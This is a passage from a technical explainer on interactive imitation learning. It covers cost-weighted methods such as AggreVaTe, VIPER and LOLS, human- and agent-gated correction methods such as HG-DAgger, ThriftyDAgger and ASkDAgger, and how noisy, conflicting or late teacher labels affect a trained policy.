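where Q is the teacher's cost-to-go and η is a learning rate. If the three steering actions start with equal probabilities and η = 0.1, one update changes them to about 0.52 for left, 0.47 for right and 0.002 for straight. The policy almost rules out the disaster at once, and hardly distinguishes between the two harmless actions.

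### A guarantee in units of cost

As the number of rounds grows, AggreVaTe's guarantee approaches

J(learner) ≤ J(teacher) + T·ε_class

ε_class is the average excess cost-to-go of the best policy the learner could represent, taken over the states collected in all rounds. The excess in each state is the cost-to-go of the policy's action minus the lowest cost-to-go of any action.

Unlike an error rate, which is a fraction of states, ε_class is an amount of cost and can be larger than 1. If policy A from the first example were the best available and had the same average on the collected states, ε_class would be 0.1 seconds, and the bound over 100 steps would be 10 seconds. The factor u disappears because ε_class already includes the cost of each mistake. Disagreeing with the teacher adds nothing to ε_class when the learner's action is equally good. For example, if a teacher passes a tree on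 the left or the right at random, and both are equally good, no learner can expect to match more than half of the labels there, but a learner that always goes left has an ε_class of zero.

The guarantee assumes unlimited data in each round. When the system tries actions at random and fits a regression model, Ross and Bagnell's penalty becomes

2 × √(number of actions) × T × √ε

where ε is now the model's excess squared error in predicting costs. With four actions and ε = 0.01, that is 0.4 per step. Halving the penalty requires a quarter of the squared error, so good performance may take a lot of data.

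AggreVaTe also gets less data from each run. A run of 1,000 steps can give DAgger 1,000 labels, but it gives AggreVaTe only one cost, and the teacher has to finish the run to provide it. Ross and Bagnell therefore suggest using DAgger to get a reasonable policy and AggreVaTe to refine it. Someone must also define the cost, whereas labels are appealing partly because nobody has to write down a reward. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) accordingly treats "value feedback" as stronger information than the teacher's actions alone.

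### Teachers that can calculate the cost

It is much easier to find out how bad each mistake is when the teacher is a program that already estimates this. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) used a trained neural network as the teacher and a decision tree as the learner. A decision tree chooses an action by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the state. Small trees are much easier to check for safety than neural networks, but a small tree can't copy everything the network does, so it matters which labels it gets wrong.

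Their method, VIPER, runs DAgger but draws training examples in proportion to

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is how much the worst possible action in state s would lower the teacher's expected return. In Pong, a video game like table tennis, this weight should be small when the ball is far away and large when the paddle is about to miss it. Bastani and colleagues report trees about a tenth of the size of DAgger's. With fewer than 1,000 nodes, the trees played perfectly on a version of Pong that supplied the positions of objects instead of pixels. (*Focus of Attention in Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Bulitko and Greiner, had earlier explored concentrating a classifier on the more important states.)

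Bastani and colleagues also constructed a task in which a learner that chooses between two policies by their rate of disagreement with the teacher picks the worse one. The teacher earns a total reward of T over T steps. One policy disagrees with the teacher in only a few steps, however long the episode, and earns nothing. The other disagrees in a constant share of the steps, but its total reward is less than 1 below the teacher's.

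VIPER gives each state a single weight, whichever action the tree chooses there. If three actions are worth 100, 99 and 0, the weight is 100, and the tree receives the same penalty for choosing the second-best action as for choosing the worst. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are significantly smaller than DAgger's but don't achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. VIPER's weighting may be one reason they fall short of that trade-off.

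When a teacher has no value estimates, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of its action probabilities instead. A teacher that gives three actions probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 produces a weight of log(0.98/0.01) ≈ 4.6, while one that is nearly indifferent, at 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, produces 0.03. This works if the teacher is most confident where mistakes reduce reward the most. They justify the substitution with a form of reinforcement learning that ties an action's probability to its value, but a human teacher's confidence may not follow the same rule.

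*Reinforcement learning with value advice* (Daswani, Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) presents RLAdvice, an algorithm that builds on DAgger. During training, the learner has limited access to an oracle that gives the expected return of any action in any state, assuming the agent plays optimally afterwards. The learner has to turn this advice into its own policy. Daswani's thesis, *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*, explains why such an oracle is useful in very large environments. An agent there needs a good representation of the environment to explore systematically, but it has to explore to find one. In the thesis, the agent uses regression to fit simple linear functions to the oracle's values.

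No one has the true optimal values for an Atari game, so Daswani and colleagues used estimates from UCT, a search program that simulates many possible continuations and records how well they turn out. They tested RLAdvice on three games and present the results as evidence that it works. But UCT needs a simulator that can return to the same position repeatedly, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't have.

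### The road only the teacher can drive

The teacher's cost-to-go measures the remaining cost if the teacher finishes the task. Ross and Bagnell concede that this can mislead a less skilful learner. Suppose a car can reach its goal by a short, narrow road with a cliff on either side or by a long, safe one. The teacher needs 10 minutes for the narrow road and 25 for the safe road. Every policy the learner can represent eventually drives off the narrow road, but some can stay on the safe one.

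At the fork, AggreVaTe compares 10 with 25 and learns to take the narrow road. Further along, none of its policies can match the teacher's low-cost actions, and the car falls off. The guarantee still holds, but ε_class is so large that the guarantee is useless. DAgger has the same problem, since it copies the teacher's turn at the fork.

Using the learner's own cost-to-go would give the right comparison. If a fall counts as 1,000 minutes, the narrow road costs the learner about 1,000 and the safe one perhaps 30. Ross and Bagnell propose a variant called NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration), which swaps the two drivers. It starts from states that the teacher visits, tries an action and lets the learner finish. For any policy π′ that the learner can represent, its guarantee approaches

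J(learner) ≤ J(π′) + T·Q_max·D

where Q_max is the largest possible cost-to-go and D measures how far the starting states differ from those that π′ visits. With T and Q_max both 1,000, even D = 0.001 gives a penalty of 1,000, the worst possible total if each step costs at most 1. So the starting states have to match those of a good policy almost exactly. In the cliff example, a teacher who always takes the narrow road provides no starting states further along the safe one, where the learner needs practice.

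*Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a more general version of this limitation. A few queries about the teacher's values can greatly reduce the data a learner needs if it can represent the teacher's policy, but access to those values does not improve the statistical guarantees if it can't. This is a worst-case result, and VIPER's trees did benefit from the teacher's values in practice. However, *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that trees extracted this way perform poorly when a tree approximates the teacher poorly.

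### Doing better than the teacher

Training a learner to agree with a teacher's corrective actions also limits how well it can perform. Once it matches every correction, its loss is zero and training stops changing it, even if the teacher's route is poor. When the teacher gives good and bad marks instead, as for Argall's robot, the limit is the teacher's judgment.

A learner can use costs to detect the teacher's own mistakes. Suppose the teacher is a driver who always goes home through town, which takes 30 minutes. If someone else drives onto the motorway and hands over the wheel, the teacher leaves at exit 3, and the trip takes 35 minutes. Leaving at exit 5 would take only 20. On the motorway, the teacher would give the label "exit 3". AggreVaTe sometimes tries exit 5, lets the teacher drive the rest of the way and records the shorter time as a lower cost, so it can learn the better exit.

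Sun and colleagues show that if the learner can represent the teacher's policy and the loss is strongly convex, the learner's cost is at most the teacher's cost, minus the reduction possible from improving on single actions of the teacher, plus a remainder that shrinks with more rounds. They report that neural-network policies outperformed imperfect teachers in their experiments.

But AggreVaTe still doesn't choose the motorway. The teacher drives the rest of the way after the choice at the fork, so the motorway appears to take 35 minutes, compared with 30 through town. The shorter trip requires two changes to the teacher's behaviour, and the times recorded at the fork reflect only one.

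*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) introduced an algorithm that can find some of these improvements. In LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), the learner performs the task up to some step and tries each available action there. After each action, the teacher finishes the run with probability β, and otherwise the learner does. If the learner has already discovered exit 5 and β = 0.5, the motorway takes an average of (35 + 20)/2 = 27.5 minutes, which is less than 30, so the learner chooses it.

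Chang and colleagues tested LOLS on dependency parsing, in which a program works out the grammatical structure of a sentence through a series of decisions. The teachers were three programs: one used the correct answer to make the best possible decision, one did so only in obvious cases, and one chose any legal action. The table shows the percentage of words that the learner attached to the right parent word. In every case, the learner chose the actions up to the decision being tested.

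| Teacher | Teacher finishes | Either finishes (LOLS) | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Good only in obvious cases | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

When the teacher finished every run, as in AggreVaTe, accuracy depended heavily on the teacher. With LOLS, accuracy was only about one point lower with the worst teacher than with the best, so most of what LOLS learned with the arbitrary teacher must have come from the measured costs. The last column shows reinforcement learning without a teacher. Its three figures differ only by chance, so their spread of 0.7 points gives a rough idea of the noise.

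Mixing can lower accuracy when the teacher is optimal. In a second task, labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, LOLS got 94.1 per cent right, against 95.6 per cent when the teacher always finished. Chang and colleagues write that LOLS significantly outperformed SEARN, an older algorithm, on all tasks, but they report a higher score for SEARN on this task, 94.9 per cent.

LOLS also needs a measured loss for every action it tries. For a sentence that takes 40 decisions with three options each, it has to complete 120 parses and score them using the correct answer. Chang and colleagues also describe a version that needs only one score per attempt, such as a visitor's response to a web page. It tries one of K actions at random, multiplies the resulting loss by K and records zero for the other actions. If there are three actions and one has a loss of 0.2, its recorded loss is 0.6 a third of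 the time and zero otherwise, which averages to the correct 0.2. Individual estimates are much noisier, so the learner needs more attempts.

Even with these losses, LOLS isn't guaranteed to find the best possible policy. It is only guaranteed that the learner will either be about as good as the teacher, with little to gain from changing any single decision, or be much better than the teacher. For β between 0 and 1, some error may remain however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues also prove that reaching a policy that no single change can improve may take a number of updates that grows as 2^T, where T is the number of decisions. For 30 decisions, 2^T is about a billion.

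D²LOLS, a later variant for language models, drops the mixing. It first trains with AggreVaTeD, the gradient version of AggreVaTe, for a set number of rounds and then switches to PPO++, a variant of the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO (*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, 2023). After the switch, the model learns from a reward instead of the teacher's cost-to-go, so it can go beyond what that cost-to-go would teach it. But a reward doesn't ensure that a learner will surpass its teacher. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, an agent that learned from both human play and the game's reward outscored its best demonstration in 14 of 42 Atari games.

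## Labels that cover only a few states

If mistakes do more harm in some states than in others, labels are more useful in the states where they do more harm. In DAgger, the teacher labels every state the learner visits, but few people would do that for long, so in practice most states have no label. Either the teacher or the agent has to choose which states to label, and the designer has to decide what the agent should conclude about the unlabeled ones.

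### The teacher takes the wheel

DAgger is awkward for human teachers. In the basic version, they steer a car that doesn't respond to them, because the learner is in control. If the system mixes the teacher's actions with the learner's, the car responds to the teacher only some of the time. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) point out in *HG-DAgger* that people need to feel how a vehicle reacts to control it well. When their commands take effect only now and then, the controls seem to lag. Drivers may then change how they steer, and the system records the changed steering as labels.

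In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the learner drives a car until the teacher sees it heading into danger. The teacher then takes over, brings the car back to safety and returns control. The system records labels only during these interventions. It adds them to the earlier data and retrains the policy, as DAgger does.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on a two-lane road with a parked car about every 30 metres, so the learner had to weave between lanes. Cloning, DAgger and HG-DAgger all started from a policy trained on 10,000 labels of a person driving. Each then went through five more rounds of about 2,000 labels. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than the other two, while DAgger became unstable in the later rounds. By the fifth round, DAgger's random choice at each step gave the learner control 56 per cent of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent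 lag made the teacher's labels worse.

Kelly and colleagues also trained policies on a real car, with simulated obstacles. In the tests, the cloned policy hit one obstacle and left the road six times. DAgger's policy hit one obstacle and left the road once, and HG-DAgger's did neither. Kelly and colleagues warn that there was too little driving for firm conclusions. The cloned policy and DAgger's each drove about a kilometre. A policy that averages one collision per kilometre has a 37 per cent chance of driving a kilometre without any, so the collision counts are weak evidence of a difference between the three methods. The cloned policy's six road departures are better evidence that it performed worse.

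The teacher gave fewer labels in HG-DAgger's last round because the learner rarely entered dangerous states. But the teacher still had to watch the whole time, and the method doesn't suit tasks in which people can't spot danger and react quickly enough.

The interventions also showed when the learner was likely to need help. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks as the policy and measured its uncertainty by the spread of their outputs. They recorded the uncertainty each time the teacher took over and averaged the last quarter of these values to get a threshold. In simulation, the trained policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometre when it started in states where its uncertainty was below the threshold, and 7.5 when it started in states where its uncertainty was above the threshold. They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but an agent could also use such a threshold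 to decide when to call the teacher.

### The agent asks for help

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, built a method in which the agent requests each intervention, so that one person can look after several robots. Two earlier methods, SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, request help when they predict a large difference between the agent's action and the teacher's. A large difference may be harmless while a gripper moves through empty space, however, and a small one can ruin a grasp. ThriftyDAgger has two other triggers:

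- Novelty is the variance between the actions proposed by several policies, each trained on a different random sample of the teacher's data. If three of them propose moving a gripper by 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 millimetres, the state is probably familiar. If they propose −8, 2 and 11, it probably isn't.
- Risk is 1 minus an estimate of how likely the robot is to finish the task from this state, with later success discounted. It can be high in a familiar state, such as one where a ring has become wedged against the peg it should slide over.

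The robot requests help when either value exceeds its threshold. The user chooses how often to be interrupted, and this rate determines the thresholds. At a rate of 1 per cent, each threshold is the value that only 1 per cent of the states visited so far exceed. Once the teacher takes over, they stay in control until the robot's proposed action is close to the teacher's and the risk is below its median. The condition for returning control is much stricter than the one for requesting help, so interventions are fewer but longer.

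A simulated robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. All the methods started from 30 demonstrations. The interactive ones then ran for 10,000 steps, while cloning got extra demonstrations. The table gives the success rate over 100 unassisted attempts after training. The other two columns are averages over successful training episodes.

| Method | Trigger | Success without help (%) | Interventions per episode | Teacher actions per episode |
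|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | None | 24 | – | – |
| SafeDAgger | Predicted disagreement | 24 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | Predicted disagreement | 48 | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | Teacher's judgment | 57 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | Risk | 49 | 0.79 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | Novelty | 49 | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger | Novelty or risk | 73 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

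Hoque and colleagues conclude that the agent chose moments at least as informative as those the teacher chose. The table doesn't quite establish this, because ThriftyDAgger collected about twice as many teacher actions per successful episode as HG-DAgger. But the number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because the risk-only version collected 35.1 and succeeded only 49 per cent of the time.

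The table also shows that a budget of 1 per cent limits the interruptions, not the work. In successful training episodes, the teacher performed 42 per cent of the actions. Hoque and colleagues define the teacher's burden as

interventions × (time lost in switching + actions per intervention)

with time measured in steps. If switching costs L steps, the burden per episode is 0.88L + 43.6 for ThriftyDAgger and 1.49L + 20.3 for HG-DAgger. ThriftyDAgger is therefore less of a burden only if each switch costs more than about 38 steps, in a task that allows at most 175. However, this formula leaves out the effort of watching the robot, which HG-DAgger requires at every step.

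Whether a person has to watch the robots matters more when there are several. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. With ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger, they played a memory game between the robots' requests. The robots completed 9.2 tasks on average with ThriftyDAgger and 5.1 with LazyDAgger, and the players found 33.0 and 20.9 pairs of cards. With HG-DAgger, people watched the robots throughout instead of playing the game, but the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. ThriftyDAgger and HG-DAgger did not clearly differ when a single surgical robot learned to route a cable. ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, with similar numbers of teacher actions.

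### Showing the teacher a plan

When an agent hands over control, the teacher doesn't find out what it was about to do. *ASKDAGGER* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) has an uncertain robot show its plan first, for example by marking on a picture which bolt it will pick up and where it will put it. If the teacher approves the plan, it becomes a training example, much as it would with a "good" mark. If the plan is wrong, the teacher gives a corrective action and may also relabel the plan as a correct example of some other command. For example, if the robot was told to take the yellow bolt but planned to take the red one, the teacher can label that plan as a correct response to a command to take the red bolt.

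The verdicts also help to set the level of uncertainty above which the system asks the teacher. If the user wants the teacher to see, for example, 90 per cent of the plans that would fail, the system needs an estimate of how often plans fail at each level of uncertainty, but it has verdicts mainly on the uncertain ones. ASkDAgger therefore also asks about some plans at random and uses a statistical model to estimate the missing verdicts. In a test on recognizing handwritten digits with a target of 90 per cent, the teacher saw 89.9 per cent of the wrong answers. Without the estimated verdicts, the system set the threshold too high and the teacher saw only 62.8 per cent.

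Random questions use up some of the teacher's time. In the same test, when the share of random questions rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the share of correct answers that went through without a question fell from about 56 to 50 per cent.

On simulated tasks in which a robot packed objects or put blocks in bowls, ASkDAgger did as well as or better than SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, with far fewer corrective actions. Its clearest advantage was with objects never named in the training commands. The robot had sometimes picked these up by mistake, and relabelling turned the mistakes into useful examples. However, the teacher in these tests was a program.

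How much effort this saves depends on whether one counts only the teacher's response time. When a person taught a real robot to insert bolts into a model engine, approving a plan took 3.7 seconds on average and giving a corrective action took 7.0. The totals were about 37 and 40 seconds when they included the time for the robot to move and for someone to reset the parts. Relabelling added only about 8 seconds, because the robot didn't have to carry out the relabelled plan. Luijkx and colleagues acknowledge that if all three kinds of answer take equal effort, their method requires more effort than the others on tasks with familiar objects. It also suits robots that choose between whole skills, such as grasping or inserting, better than robots that need a new command many times a second.

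### What silence means

However the teacher and the agent choose the labelled states, most of the recording has no comment. What silence shows about an action depends on the teacher's habits. Suppose the agent's actions are right 80 per cent of the time. One teacher speaks up mainly about mistakes, and is silent after 95 per cent of right actions and 30 per cent of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, an action that this teacher lets pass is right with probability

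(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.93

so silence is mild approval. Another teacher mainly gives praise, and is silent after 40 per cent of right actions and 90 per cent of wrong ones. The probability then falls to 0.64, and silence is a bad sign. If a third teacher is looking at a phone and is equally silent either way, it stays at 0.8.

HG-DAgger avoids the question by discarding every state in which the learner was in control. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, argue that this wastes information, because a teacher who could have taken over and didn't has judged the situation acceptable. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, turns both interventions and the lack of them into constraints on the learner's value function. For example, a designer could require the estimated cost-to-go to be below some limit wherever the teacher did not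 intervene and above it wherever the teacher did. This is weaker than treating each uncorrected action as a label, since the action only has to be good enough. They report that a car learned to avoid collisions from scratch using a few hundred samples (about one minute) of expert control.

A teacher's silence just before an intervention usually doesn't mean approval. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) puts the typical delay between a robot's first wrong move and the user's reaction at one to two seconds. A robot that acts 20 times a second takes 20 to 40 steps in that time. If the robot counts all of them as approved, it learns to repeat the mistake that made the teacher step in.

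Earlier methods often discarded the last steps before a user stopped the robot, but Liu and colleagues relabel them. The user says what the robot should have done, such as moving closer to the cup. A language model then picks from a list the action that best fits this advice, and the system uses it as the label for those steps. The relabelled steps show the robot how to avoid the mistake, whereas a takeover shows only how to recover from it. In the experiments, users typed their advice, and it improved success rates by 17.8 per cent on average even when nobody took over the controls.

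A person who doesn't press a button may react in other ways. *Towards Better Robot Learners* (Candon, 2025) describes ongoing research into how robots could learn from people's non-verbal behaviour together with their deliberate feedback. For example, if a kitchen robot hands someone an ingredient too early, they may say nothing but put it aside.

The designer can also ask the teacher to mark the uncorrected stretches. Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*, do this with a single button. Every step counts as good by default. If the robot goes wrong and the teacher can't easily fix it, pressing the button labels all further steps as bad until the teacher presses it again. Training ignores the steps labelled bad. The teacher might press the button when the robot has knocked an object off the table, or when its arm has twisted into a position that is hard to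 steer out of. Not pressing the button therefore means that the steps are good, but only if the teacher is paying attention. The button doesn't relabel earlier steps, so those taken while the teacher was reacting still count as good.

### How much a correction should count

If an agent keeps the uncorrected steps as labels, they will far outnumber the corrections. Suppose a recording has 1,000 states and the teacher corrected 20 of them. If every state counts equally and the average loss is about the same in both groups, the corrections make up 2 per cent of the total loss. A policy that can't fit every label will therefore reduce its loss most by fitting the uncorrected steps.

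Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, observed that people tend to take over when a robot arm has trouble entering a bottleneck, a part of the task that requires precision, and to return control once the arm is through. Interventions therefore show both where the difficult part is and how to get past it. The paper's method, Intervention Weighted Regression, treats an intervention as a kind of implicit reward, but it still trains the policy by supervised learning, with more weight on the teacher's corrective actions.

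To give the 20 corrections half of the loss, each needs a weight w such that

20 × w = 980 × 1

so w = 49. Suppose the policy can't tell 41 of the recorded states apart. In 40 of them the robot went straight and the teacher didn't object, and in the last one the teacher corrected it to the left. With equal weights, training with the log loss gives "left" a probability of 1/41, or about 2 per cent. With a weight of 49, it becomes 49/(49 + 40), or about 55 per cent.

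If the teacher was right and had been slow to react in the other 40 states, the larger weight lets the policy learn a correction it would otherwise have missed, but if the teacher gave the label by accident, one mistake outweighs 40 correct labels. The weights also make training less stable, because the result depends more on a few examples. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of examples by dividing the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 1,960²/49,000 ≈ 78, so the 1,000 states average out noise only about as well as 78 equally weighted ones.

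Chisari and colleagues' method, CEILing, combines their button with the same kind of weight, the current ratio of uncorrected to corrected steps. A ratio of 49 would be unusual in their experiments. In simulation, teachers corrected about 16 per cent of steps, which gives a weight of about 5, excluding the initial demonstrations. When a real robot learned to pick up a cube, teachers corrected only 3 per cent of steps, which gives a weight of about 32.

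Twelve people trained simulated robots to close a microwave, push a button, lift a saucepan lid and unplug a charger. The interactive methods all started from 10 demonstrations and trained for 100 episodes. Chisari and colleagues then tested the better methods on four tasks with a real robot. The table averages the success rates over the tasks, in per cent:

| Method | Uncorrected steps | Simulated tasks | Real robot |
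|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, 10 demonstrations | – | 37.8 | not tested |
| Good and bad marks only | Kept unless marked bad | 49.0 | not tested |
| HG-DAgger | Discarded | 72.8 | 77.0 |
| Cloning, 100 demonstrations | – | 74.5 | 60.5 |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | All kept | 85.3 | 83.0 |
| CEILing | Kept unless marked bad | 91.8 | 88.5 |

Intervention Weighted Regression did better than HG-DAgger, so teachers' silence provided useful information in these tasks. Giving teachers a button to reject bad stretches helped further, although it reduced the share of simulated steps they corrected from 20 to 16 per cent, and they marked only another 4 per cent as bad. Less skilled teachers gained most from the button. Its advantage over Intervention Weighted Regression was small compared with the variation between users, which reached 12 percentage points on some tasks.

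Marks without corrections did poorly. They can only select from what the robot already does, and the teachers' timing was often slightly off.

A weight can also depend on how surprising the mistake was. ASkDAgger trains most often on recent cases where the robot was fairly confident in a plan the teacher rejected, and least often on cases where the robot was confident and correct. Luijkx and colleagues found this helped most when the robot had to switch to a very different set of objects.

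### Spending a fixed budget

Some researchers have limited the number of labels to study which states should get them. In *Teaching on a Budget* (Torrey and Taylor, 2013), a trained teacher agent can suggest an action to a student only a fixed number of times. Torrey and Taylor tested several ways of choosing when to give this advice in Pac-Man and in Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. The same amount of advice had different effects depending on when the teacher gave it.

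Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe two of these strategies. In importance advising, the teacher gives advice when

max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a) > t

where Q is the teacher's own estimate of each action's value and t is a threshold. VIPER uses nearly the same quantity to choose training examples. In mistake correcting, the student announces its intended action, and the teacher spends advice only if the state is important and the action is wrong.

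Suppose a game has 1,000 steps, of which 25 are important and spread evenly. The student would choose wrongly in 40 per cent of states, and the teacher can give 20 pieces of advice. If the teacher gives all the advice in the first 20 steps, it covers half an important step on average and prevents 0.2 serious mistakes. Importance advising covers the first 20 important steps and prevents 8. Mistake correcting prevents all 10 serious mistakes and leaves 10 pieces of advice unused.

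The threshold t has to suit the budget. If t is too low, the teacher uses up its advice on trivial choices, and if t is too high, some of the budget goes unused. Mistake correcting also requires the student to announce every move, which Fachantidis and colleagues consider unrealistic for a person playing a fast game.

The teacher's Q-values have the same weakness as AggreVaTe's costs: they assume that the teacher will choose the later actions too. A Pac-Man player who doesn't plan ahead may not follow up a far-sighted suggestion, and can end up worse off for taking it. Their experiments also suggest that a teacher should be consistent. They recommend looking at both a teacher's average score and how much the scores vary relative to that average.

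The students here are reinforcement learners that follow the advice and keep learning from the game's reward. Advice in a few states changes what they experience, and they learn about the other states from the reward. A student that learns only from labels cannot use reward to learn about the states without labels.

### Decisive states and ordinary ones

Concentrated labels work well when a few states decide the outcome. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and fails if the agent gets any of them wrong. It gets 95 ordinary steps right 99.9 per cent of the time and five difficult ones right 80 per cent of the time. It then finishes the task with probability

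0.999⁹⁵ × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.30

If labels on the difficult steps raise the agent's accuracy there to 98 per cent, it finishes the task 82 per cent of the time. If the ordinary steps were made perfect instead, it would finish only 33 per cent of the time. Threading a ring over a peg is similar, because most of the difficulty is in the grasp and the placement.

Concentrating labels on the difficult steps can also fail. In the same calculation, if training on those steps lowers accuracy on the ordinary ones from 99.9 to 99 per cent, the agent finishes the task only 35 per cent of the time, which removes nearly all of the gain. This can happen when the labels come only from recoveries. A car trained on few examples of normal driving may learn to steer sharply, because the teacher did so in most of the labelled states.

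Chisari's results may show this slightly. On the microwave task, policies cloned from 10 demonstrations succeeded 78 per cent of the time. HG-DAgger started from the same number of demonstrations and added corrections from 100 episodes, but succeeded only 74 per cent of the time. Intervention Weighted Regression, which also kept the uncorrected steps, reached 88 per cent. HG-DAgger's results varied widely between users, so the 4-point drop may be chance, but the corrections clearly didn't help much.

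In Kelly's driving experiments, HG-DAgger started with a much better dataset, which had 10,000 labels of ordinary driving. These labels made up at least half of the final dataset, so recoveries never outnumbered them. ASkDAgger gets labels for ordinary behaviour by also adding the plans that the teacher approves to its dataset. In the later stages of the engine task, approved plans made up most of the new examples.

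## Labels that are wrong or contradict each other

A teacher can choose exactly the right states to label and still label them wrongly. Four kinds of fault affect a trained policy in different ways:

- A slip is an occasional mistake, such as pressing the wrong key, that differs from one occasion to the next.
- A bias is a mistake the teacher makes consistently, such as always turning the wheel too far.
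- A disagreement occurs when equally good teachers give the same state different labels.
- A delay means that a label arrives late, so the agent attaches it to the wrong state or action.

### More labels remove slips but not bias

Suppose the right steering angle in some state is 10 degrees, and the teacher's labels scatter around it with a standard deviation of 6 degrees. A policy that minimizes squared error outputs the average of the labels for states it treats alike. The average of n labels is typically wrong by 6/√n degrees, which is 6 degrees for one label and 1 degree for 36.

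Now suppose the teacher also turns 5 degrees too far every time. The typical error becomes

√(5² + 6²/n)

which is 7.8 degrees for one label, 5.1 for 36 and never less than 5. More rounds of DAgger don't help, because the teacher adds the same 5 degrees to every new label. Testing the policy against the teacher's labels doesn't reveal the problem either, since a policy that turns 5 degrees too far agrees with them perfectly. DAgger's guarantee still holds, but it now compares the learner with a driver who always over-steers.

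The effect of this bias depends on its size. Suppose a car is 1 metre to the right of the middle of its lane, and the correct action would bring it back in one step. If the policy turns 1.5 times as far as it should, the car ends up 0.5 metres to the left, then 0.25 metres to the right, and gradually settles in the middle. If it turns twice as far as it should, the car keeps swinging between 1 metre right and 1 metre left. If it turns any further, the swings grow until the car leaves the road.

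In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) tested random labelling errors in 100 simulated grid worlds with five actions. They replaced the teacher's label with a random action 30 per cent of the time. Cloning and DAgger both still matched the teacher's performance, though they needed more data than with clean labels. If the random action can also be the right one, about 76 per cent of the labels are right and each wrong action gets only 6 per cent, so it soon becomes clear which action is right. But the policy has to choose the most common label. If it picked actions in the same proportions as the labels, it would complete 30 steps without a mistake only about once in 3,800 attempts.

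Averaging also requires several labels for similar states. A very flexible policy may fit each wrong label separately, which is one reason set-based training did so much better than exact targets when corrections were noisy. The error rates in Judah's loss also limit the effect of a single wrong label, but they don't correct for a teacher who makes the same mistake every time.

### When good teachers disagree

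Suppose there is an obstacle straight ahead. Half the labels steer 1 unit to the left of it and half steer 1 unit to the right, or −1 and +1. A policy that outputs m has an average squared error of

½(m + 1)² + ½(m − 1)² = m² + 1

This is smallest at m = 0, so the policy drives straight into the obstacle, although none of the teachers would have done so. More labels don't help. Averaging removes slips because errors in opposite directions cancel out, but here the labels that cancel out are both correct. Even a 60 per cent majority for the left only moves the output to −0.2, which may not be enough to clear the obstacle.

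A classifier that chooses between "left" and "right" has no middle option. If the labels are evenly split, training with the log loss gives each side a probability of 50 per cent, and either choice avoids the obstacle. But the policy must keep to one side. If it draws a new action at random in four successive states with evenly split labels, it picks the same side every time in only one case out of eight. Often the first step determines the side, because the labels slightly to the left of centre come mostly from teachers who were passing on the left. Energy-based and diffusion policies can also represent both options, even when actions are continuous.

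A single consistent teacher can cause a similar problem if the policy is too simple. Laskey and colleagues simulated an object that the policy had to push to a goal. The object was four times as heavy in part of the space, so the right force there was different, and the teacher's labels were correct in both regions. The cloned policy trained only on the lighter region, where the teacher stayed, and eventually matched the teacher's performance. DAgger's learner strayed into the heavier region, had to fit one linear rule to the labels from both, and never reached the teacher's performance.

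### When the label arrives late

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and its policy acts ten times a second. If the teacher's labels arrive half a second late, the system attaches each one to a state five steps after the one the teacher meant. This does no harm on a straight road, because neighbouring states have the same label. But at the start of a bend, the first five states get the label "straight", so the policy learns to turn 5 metres too late. At the end of the bend, it learns to keep turning for 5 metres too long.

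A constant delay therefore biases the labels, and collecting more of them doesn't remove the bias. If the delay varies, states near the start of the bend get a mixture of "straight" and "turn" labels, and a policy that averages them turns too little.

Late marks can be worse than late corrections. If an agent makes a wrong move and then recovers, a "bad" mark that arrives one step late labels the recovery as bad.

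### How Advise adds up conflicting marks

A teacher may mark the same action good on one occasion and bad on another. *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, introduced Advise, an algorithm that estimates how likely the action is to be right. It describes the teacher with one number, the consistency C, which is the probability that a mark is correct.

Suppose an action has received G good marks and B bad ones in some state, and write D for G − B. If the action is right, the probability of these marks is proportional to C^G × (1 − C)^B. If it is wrong, C and 1 − C change places. With even odds at the start, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is right, and the factors that both cases share cancel out:

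C^D / (C^D + (1 − C)^D)

If C = 0.8 and an action has three good marks and one bad, D is 2 and the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94. With C = 0.55, the same four marks give only 0.60. At C = 0.5 the teacher is guessing, so the probability is 0.5 regardless of the marks.

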